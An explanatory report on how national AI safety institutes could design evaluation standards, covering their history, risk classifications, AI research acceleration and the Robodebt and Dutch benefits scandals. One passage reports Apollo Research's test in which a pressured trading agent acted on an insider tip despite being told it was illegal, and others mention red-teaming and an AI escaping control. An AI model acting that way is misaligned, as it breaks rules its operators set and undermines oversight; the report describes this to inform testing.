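# Designing a national AI safety institute's evaluation standards across near-term and long-term risks

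## What is a national AI safety institute, and what is an evaluation standard?

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates AI systems and develops methods and guidance for evaluating them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore, France and the European Union soon had institutes or similar bodies. An evaluation standard is an agreed document that sets out what testers must examine, how they should examine it and how they should report the results. Some are voluntary guidance, some are formal technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and some are legal requirements.

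"AI safety institute" is still the general term, although official names have moved away from it. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Origins

The idea of a national AI safety institute is usually credited to Britain. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, that the prime minister had announced the AI Safety Institute on 26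 October 2023 and that the government had published its functions on 2 November, during the AI summit at Bletchley Park. Most accounts therefore date the institute to November.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It argued for a state body because developers were running most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. National security tests also require very sensitive knowledge, which the department thought only governments could use. The institute would not act as a regulator, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or declare any system "safe".

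The US institute focused more on standards from the start. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues group the UK, US and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI, not AI in general, and have no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does much of the same testing but also regulates the whole European market.

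In May 2024, as a second AI summit opened in Seoul, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans for a global network of institutes (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name describes work that governments can agree on even when they disagree about how dangerous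 AI is.

### What the changes of name signalled

Peter Kyle, who succeeded Donelan as technology secretary after a change of government, renamed the British institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle added in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". These two statements are hard to reconcile, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, and the institute had published its own bias test in February 2024.

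Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would handle bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also still considered the more distant possibility that harm might come from AI models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. So the renamed institute kept its concern with long-term risk, but among present harms it focused on crime and left out discrimination. The institute has since moved from Kyle's old department to the Cabinet Office.

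In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticized "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and directed the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its tasks still include making voluntary agreements with developers and helping with voluntary standards.

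The American institute's third name has less to do with testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order left the legal definition unchanged. By mid-October, CAISI had become CAISSI. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

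ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, described a center that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's officials had begun reporting informally to the White House. For anyone who hopes to build a standard on an institute's work, the loss of published results matters more than a change of name.

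### Benchmarks, guidance, technical standards and laws

People use the word "standard" for at least four different things.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. For example, the British institute tested language models released between 2021 and 2023 on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%, according to the AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Such scores allow comparison between models, but they do not establish whether 60% is dangerous or who should respond. A government can still build policy around a benchmark. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes a June order that required NIST, the National Security Agency and other agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process within 60 days.

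Guidance is advice from a public body about good practice. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known American example. An institute can write guidance quickly and change it when the science changes, but companies can ignore it.

A formal technical standard is a text that a recognised standards body has adopted through its own procedure. For AI, the leading bodies are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations have equal votes on their joint AI committee, SC 42. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, describes the process as led by industry and driven by consensus. The committee's standards are voluntary, although customers and insurers may come to expect them.

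A legal requirement is a duty that a court or regulator can enforce. Only a legislature, or an authority acting under its laws, can create one. Lawmakers often refer to a technical standard instead of writing technical detail into a statute, which can make a voluntary standard binding in practice.

### From guidance to law

Robustness testing checks whether a system still works when its inputs differ from those its builders used, such as when a photograph is blurred or a question contains a spelling mistake.

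The American starting point is a 2024 NIST plan that listed topics ready for international standardisation. Fort notes that these topics included shared practices for "testing, evaluation, verification, and validation", which include robustness tests. To take such a practice further, a national member of ISO or the IEC proposes a project, because the committee, SC 42, does not set its own agenda. If the members approve the project, their delegates negotiate a text. SC 42 has already published work on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI.

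In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two regional standards bodies that cooperate with ISO and the IEC, are writing the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. The Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of robustness, but it leaves the measurement to standards. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. A company may choose another method, but then it has to show that it meets the requirement.

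Governments can make a standard binding more quickly through procurement than through legislation. A health ministry buying a diagnostic tool can require a robustness test in its tender, citing an ISO document or an institute's guidance, without a parliamentary vote. The requirement binds only the firms that want the contract.

This example shows the stages of the route, but a single text does not necessarily pass through them in order. SC 42's work on robustness began before NIST drew up its plan, and Fort described the institutes' part in standard-setting up to August 2024 as "fairly limited so far". The process is also slow. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, while the microbiology scores above went from near failure to a majority of correct answers in two. ISO and the IEC sell most of their standards, so a small charity that wants to check a public system may have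 to pay to read the test.

### Three ways for institutes to work with standards bodies

Fort proposes bringing the institutes, which have technical staff and government backing, into this process. She compares three groupings of countries by their responsiveness (whether the group can keep pace with AI), legitimacy (whether those affected will trust the result) and expertise.

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
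|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Standards that depend on shared values and appetite for risk, such as safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Standards that build mutual trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive group, modelled on the membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Standards that gain from wide participation, such as shared methods for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings |

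Fort intends the three to run side by side, with the institutes keeping them consistent. A dozen like-minded governments can agree on a threshold fairly fast, but India or Brazil would have little reason to adopt one they had no part in setting.

Parts of the scheme are now out of date. NIST lists among CAISI's tasks assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". These tasks fit poorly with a mutual baseline agreed with China, and not much better with a partnership of equals among allies. Interpretability is also an odd example for the global group, since NIST's 2024 plan listed it among the topics that still needed basic scientific work, and a slow committee with little expertise seems a poor place to begin that work.

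### What goes into an evaluation standard

Whatever its legal form, a usable evaluation standard needs six parts. The bias test that the British institute published in 2024 can illustrate them. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend a career for each. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figure was 13%, and "historian" took most of the rest. A standard built around this test might contain the following:

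- Scope: the systems and uses it covers, here chatbots that give career advice to young people.
- Claim to be tested: a statement that the results could prove wrong, such as "the advice does not depend on the parents' occupation".
- Method: the procedure, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Testers would submit pairs of profiles that differ only in the parents' jobs, many times over.
- Reporting: what the testers must disclose, including the version of the model, the prompts, the number of runs and the share of each recommendation.
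- Decision rule: the result that counts as a failure, and what has to happen next.
- Review date: the day by which someone must check that the test still works.

The institute's own experiment had a method and results but no decision rule, in keeping with its policy of never declaring a system safe. A gap of 80 percentage points looks bad under any rule, but judging a gap of five points requires one.

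The scope must also state whether the test covers a model or a system. The model is the trained component, and the system is that model together with its tools, data, interface, safeguards and human users. A demonstration by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, shows why the difference matters. Its researchers connected a language model to tools for trading shares and sending emails at a fictional company, told it that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure and then gave it an insider tip. According to the AI Safety Institute, the agent traded on the tip 70% of the time. A written quiz on financial law would have missed this behaviour because it would have tested only what the model knew.

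The main kinds of test are these:

- Automated capability assessments put large sets of questions or tasks to a model and score the answers.
- Red-teaming sets experts to probe a model by hand and try to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with an AI model and without it.
- Agent evaluations give a model tools and a long task, and record how far it gets unaided.
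- Decision audits check a sample of a system's past decisions against the rules or the true facts.
- Monitoring after release uses incident reports and data on real use to find what earlier tests missed.

### The four areas a standard might cover

Automated decision systems make or shape decisions about people, often using fixed rules or a simple statistical model. For example, a program might compare benefit claims with tax records and flag some claimants for investigation. Such a program falls outside the remit of a typical first-wave institute because it isn't advanced, but a mistake can cost a family its income.

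A technical failure happens when a system does not do what its builders intended because of error, unreliability, changed conditions or weak security. For example, a tool that reads X-rays may lose accuracy when a hospital replaces its scanners, and nobody may notice for months.

For frontier models, the question is what a person, or the model acting as an agent, could do with the newest capabilities. The AI Security Institute compared leading models' hacking skills and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards, so the lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

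Societal effects are changes across many people or institutions that testing a single system's outputs cannot reveal. The same institute has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published them in *Science*. Such experiments can measure how far a conversation shifts a participant's opinion, but whether millions of these conversations would change an election also depends on who has them, what else those people read and how their opponents respond.

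## Does the division into near-term and long-term risks help decide what to test?

People who write about AI policy often divide risks into near-term and long-term. Near-term risks are harms that are already occurring or expected soon, such as a benefits program wrongly accusing a claimant. Long-term risks are harms expected later or from more capable systems, such as humans losing control of an advanced AI. These labels are a poor guide to what an institute needs to test, because each combines several questions whose answers often differ.

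### The dispute

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe argue that the warnings draw effort away from helping people whom AI is harming now. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Other critics doubt that anyone can do useful work on catastrophic risks yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

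People who give priority to severe risks reply that some harms leave no chance to learn from the first case. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, testers would need to know before its release, and a good test can take years to develop. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

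Some of this disagreement is moral. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that people differ over whether they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and over whether the worst-off should come first. Some of it is empirical, about how fast AI will advance and whether early work can help. The two sides also misread each other. In reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close.

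### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing. Participants then rated the dangers.

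These are the changes that the existential headlines produced, compared with the control group, with significance judged after a correction for testing many hypotheses:

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 in the US) | Study 2 (3,000 in the US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
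| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines raised concern about extinction by about a quarter of a point, and in most of the comparisons they did not lower concern about present harms. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which had a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off. The larger third study did not reproduce this drop, which on its own would support the critics. Participants in every group of that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from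 this research that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong for mixed results, though on balance the evidence about public opinion goes against the critics.

The three experiments don't show how an institute would divide its budget, because none of them measured spending or hiring. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. A director with a fixed number of posts can add staff to one area only by taking them from another. The participants were also members of the public, recruited through a survey website, who read a few headlines once, whereas an institute's priorities form over years among ministers, donors and senior staff. In 2025 a minister dropped bias from the British institute's remit, citing crime and national security. A survey of newspaper readers would not have predicted that decision,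 and it is not a clear example of distant catastrophe displacing present harm either.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health increase concern more.

### Four questions inside two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that authors used "near-term" and "long-term" to answer four separate questions:

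- Capabilities: does the issue arise from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does the harm fall soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the issue well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

The answer to each question lies on a spectrum, and writers often use one question to define near-term issues and another to define long-term ones. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that depend on far more advanced AI. An effect of today's software that appears in thirty years fits neither definition.

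The six cases below show how the answers come apart. The entries are rough judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | System needed | When the harm falls | Certainty | Extremity | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benefits program wrongly flags claimants | Fixed rules or simple statistics | Now | High: auditors can count the errors | Severe for a household, and widespread if the program is national | Near-term |
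| An X-ray tool loses accuracy when a hospital changes its scanners | Specialised AI in use today | Now, perhaps unnoticed for months | High, once someone checks | Severe for some patients | Near-term |
| Criminals use a downloadable model to attack a power company | Models available today | Now or soon | High for attacks in general, lower for large blackouts | Anything from a nuisance to a national emergency | Either |
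| A model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen | Today's frontier models or their successors | Possibly soon | Partial: tests exist, but real attempts may differ | Very many deaths | Long-term |
| Data-hungry services change what people expect of privacy | Systems in use today | Gradually, over decades | Low for the eventual effect | Slight for one person, large for a society | Near-term |
| An AI that does research escapes its developer's control | Probably more capable than today's | Unknown | Low: mostly argument and laboratory evidence | Possibly global and irreversible | Long-term |

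The privacy case is labelled "near-term" because the software already exists, but its harm may take longer to appear than any other in the table. The pathogen case is labelled "long-term" because it is extreme and uncertain, although testers can already ask a model questions about microbiology. The power company case could fit either label, so an institute with separate near-term and long-term teams might assign it to both, or each team might leave it to the other.

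Even where a label fits, it does little to help choose a test method. The benefits program and the X-ray tool are both plainly near-term, but the benefits program needs an audit of past decisions against the law, while the X-ray tool needs a check on new images whenever the equipment changes.

Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote for researchers choosing topics, so their questions are more useful for understanding why people care about a risk than for working out how to test for it. Anyone writing a standard also has to record how the harm happens and whether anyone could undo it.

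### Catastrophes that build up

The two labels also encourage the idea that present harms stay small and that catastrophe arrives separately, later. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

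Kasirzadeh illustrates the alternative with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Fragile markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, governments busy at home fail to cooperate, and regional wars follow. No single AI system is powerful enough to cause any of this alone.

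One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that a society could not recover, since most economies did. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early warnings. But the paper leaves open how to set the thresholds at which accumulated damage becomes critical, and a standard could not use the idea without those thresholds.

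The distinction changes what an institute should collect. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks call for many sector bodies that share data, as financial regulators do when they watch for a banking crisis. If the accumulative account is even partly right, records of fraud, wrongful decisions and lost trust matter even to someone concerned only with catastrophe. How much they matter depends on a causal chain that Kasirzadeh describes but does not quantify.

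### Policies both camps can support

People can agree on a test without first settling their disagreements about near-term and long-term risks. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties agree on a policy but leave their different reasons for it unresolved, as states did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas recommend this when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent.

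They suggest four areas: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate, and limits on opaque surveillance and manipulation. For example, one official may want to limit disinformation to protect the next election, and another may want to limit it so that society can still recognise and discuss a far greater danger in twenty years. Both can support the same test of how well a model writes false news stories.

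Stix and Maas also use history to argue that splits are harmful. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers reduced their field to a caricature and lost them a chance to influence policy. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who united against anti-missile systems helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three cases picked to support an argument can't establish a rule, but they make it plausible that fragmentation does harm.

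Stix and Maas list several limits of this approach. An agreement may break when circumstances change, because nobody worked out how far it extended. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. An evaluation standard is fairly well protected against that last problem because it has to name a procedure. Two officials who fear different risks can agree that testers must report the model version and the number of runs. They may still disagree about which test to pay for first, which is a question for the section on budgets.

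### How distant are the "long-term" risks?

Risks labelled "long-term" may arrive sooner than the label implies. One of the main routes to severe risk is AI that speeds up AI research, since each generation of models could then help build the next one faster. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this speed-up has begun.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside study of the question. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.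 METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central figure at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Results on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

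Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability across the field. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, so the result supports the faster pace but not METR's explanation for it.

Cotra (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more training compute (computing power) and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, discovery rises with the square root of labour,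 so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

If that process compounds, Cotra argues, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But squaring magnifies any error in the first estimate, so an estimate of two becomes four, while an estimate of three becomes nine. The extrapolation also assumes that no new bottleneck appears. METR found no obvious one for the coming year. That is a short period to extrapolate from, but it is long enough to matter to an institute that has not yet written its test.

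AI progress can be fast while the catastrophic risk from current models remains low. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

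The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about a demanding milestone, commercially available AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047.

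These results are compatible with METR's, because an AI could transform AI research long before it outperformed most lawyers and accountants. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and its shorter-term forecasts were soon out of date. Participants expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a human three to four hours, with 80% reliability, up from a starting point of one and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

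Even the cautious forecast is soon by the standards of a public body. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of the milestone by 2039, and a committee that revises its standards every five years would do so only two or three times before then.

### A classification to use instead

A better starting point is to sort risks by how the harm comes about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses three categories:

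- Malicious use: criminal activity and AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

This puts a chatbot that invents a fact in the same category as an AI that escapes its operators. In both cases the system does something its developer didn't intend, and testers look for the fault in the system's behaviour. For malicious use, they have to ask what a hostile person could achieve with the system. The review covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes the benefits program, and none of the review's eight headings is specifically about discrimination. A national standard would have to cover both.

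How urgently to act depends on more than the mechanism of harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) matches the response to how a harm develops, with quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and sustained monitoring for effects that accumulate slowly. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Its list of risks is less useful because the categories overlap. A cyberattack that destroyed a national grid could belong under critical systems, misuse, or "catastrophic and existential risks".

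A standard could combine the two approaches and record five things about each risk:

| Field | Possible entries | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic effect | The kind of test |
| Status | Already occurring, possible with existing systems, or dependent on a named capability | Whether to count incidents, run experiments or watch for the capability |
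| Evidence | Recorded harm, experiments or argument only | How far to trust an estimate, and what research to commission |
| Course | Sudden or accumulating | Whether one test before use is enough, or measurement must continue |
| Severity and reversibility | How many people, how badly, and whether anyone can undo it | How early to test, and whether a bad result should stop deployment |

The benefits program would be classified as a malfunction that is already occurring, whose recorded harm is accumulating and severe but partly reversible through repayment. This classification supports regular audits of real decisions. If legislators had written an unfair rule and the software applied it correctly, the mechanism would be different and an accuracy test would miss the problem.

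The AI that does research would be entered as a malfunction risk that depends on a named capability. The evidence for it consists of argument and some experiments, and the harm would probably be sudden and possibly irreversible. This risk calls for testing before use, including internal use, because a developer may use a model for its own research months before selling it, and a test at public release would then come too late.

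The status field needs a trigger as well as a review date. For research automation, the trigger might be an outside estimate that AI has doubled a developer's rate of progress. By METR's central estimate, at least one developer has roughly reached that point, so an institute using this classification would already have to move the risk from "watch for the capability" to "run experiments".

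## How should simple automated decision systems be evaluated?

Some of the most harmful software governments have used did little more than match records and perform simple division. The harm an automated decision system does depends mostly on how many people it covers, what happens to those it gets wrong and how easily they can correct the mistake, and much less on how sophisticated the software is. The capability tests used on frontier models would reveal no problem in a benefits system, so testers need other methods, and cases from Australia and the Netherlands suggest which ones.

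### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on it in July 2023. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Australian law based each fortnight's benefit on the person's actual earnings in that fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings themselves, and employers separately reported pay to the tax office, often as a single annual figure.

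The Department of Human Services had compared the two records for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a lead. Staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if that settled nothing, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Robodebt planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible:

1. The software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the recipient had reported.
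2. The department told the recipient to go online and explain any difference.
3. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Where the average was higher than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department treated the excess benefit as a debt, and often added a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, at A$2,000 each, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while she is claiming. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to all 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing. Assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 she would be due only A$50, so the software finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights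 she claimed. She receives a demand for A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. Her annual income is correct, so a tester who checked only that the software had copied the tax figures properly would have found no fault.

The method would have been harmless if recipients had steady earnings, but hardly any did. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and described the results on the blog Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a financial year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to 5–10% for parenting payments. More than 90% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight.

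The department could have run that check before launch. It could also have taken old files in which staff had already obtained pay records, applied averaging to them and counted how often the two methods gave different debts. Such a decision audit needs no knowledge of AI. Only about 40% of the people contacted in the scheme's 2015 pilots got in touch, which should have been a warning. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the inquiry concluded that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to raise debts that were "probably inaccurate". The department fully launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

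The scheme also had a more basic legal fault. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful, and in February 2015 ministers heard that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the proposal was being drafted, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. It cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison.

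The Ombudsman's investigation is a warning for evaluators. After examining the rules in the software, the Ombudsman was satisfied that the program raised accurate debts from the information available to it. But the Ombudsman had compared the program with its own specification, and the specification was wrong. The scheme ran for another two and a half years and stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. The Federal Court later made a declaration to the same effect, which Murphy (2021) set out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* when approving a settlement.

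By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). In that judgment, which approved a further A$475 million in compensation, the judge also noted many documented deaths connected to a debt claim.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

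Robodebt used the same faulty arithmetic for everyone, whereas the Dutch tax authority used software to help decide whom to suspect. Its risk classification model scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials made extra checks on the high scorers. A press report archived in the AI Incident Database dates the system to 2013 and lists dual nationality and low income among its risk indicators. Researchers at Amnesty International found that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

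The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately (Amnesty International, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, 2021). The scandal brought down the government. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for supervisory action (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

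Anyone with access to the list of inputs could have spotted the citizenship field in minutes. A paired test that varied only citizenship, like the one on career advice for teenagers, would have measured its effect. But deleting the field would not have been enough. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a seemingly neutral feature such as a postal code can act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. Testers therefore also need to compare, across groups, how often the system selects people and how often the people it selects turn out to have done nothing wrong.

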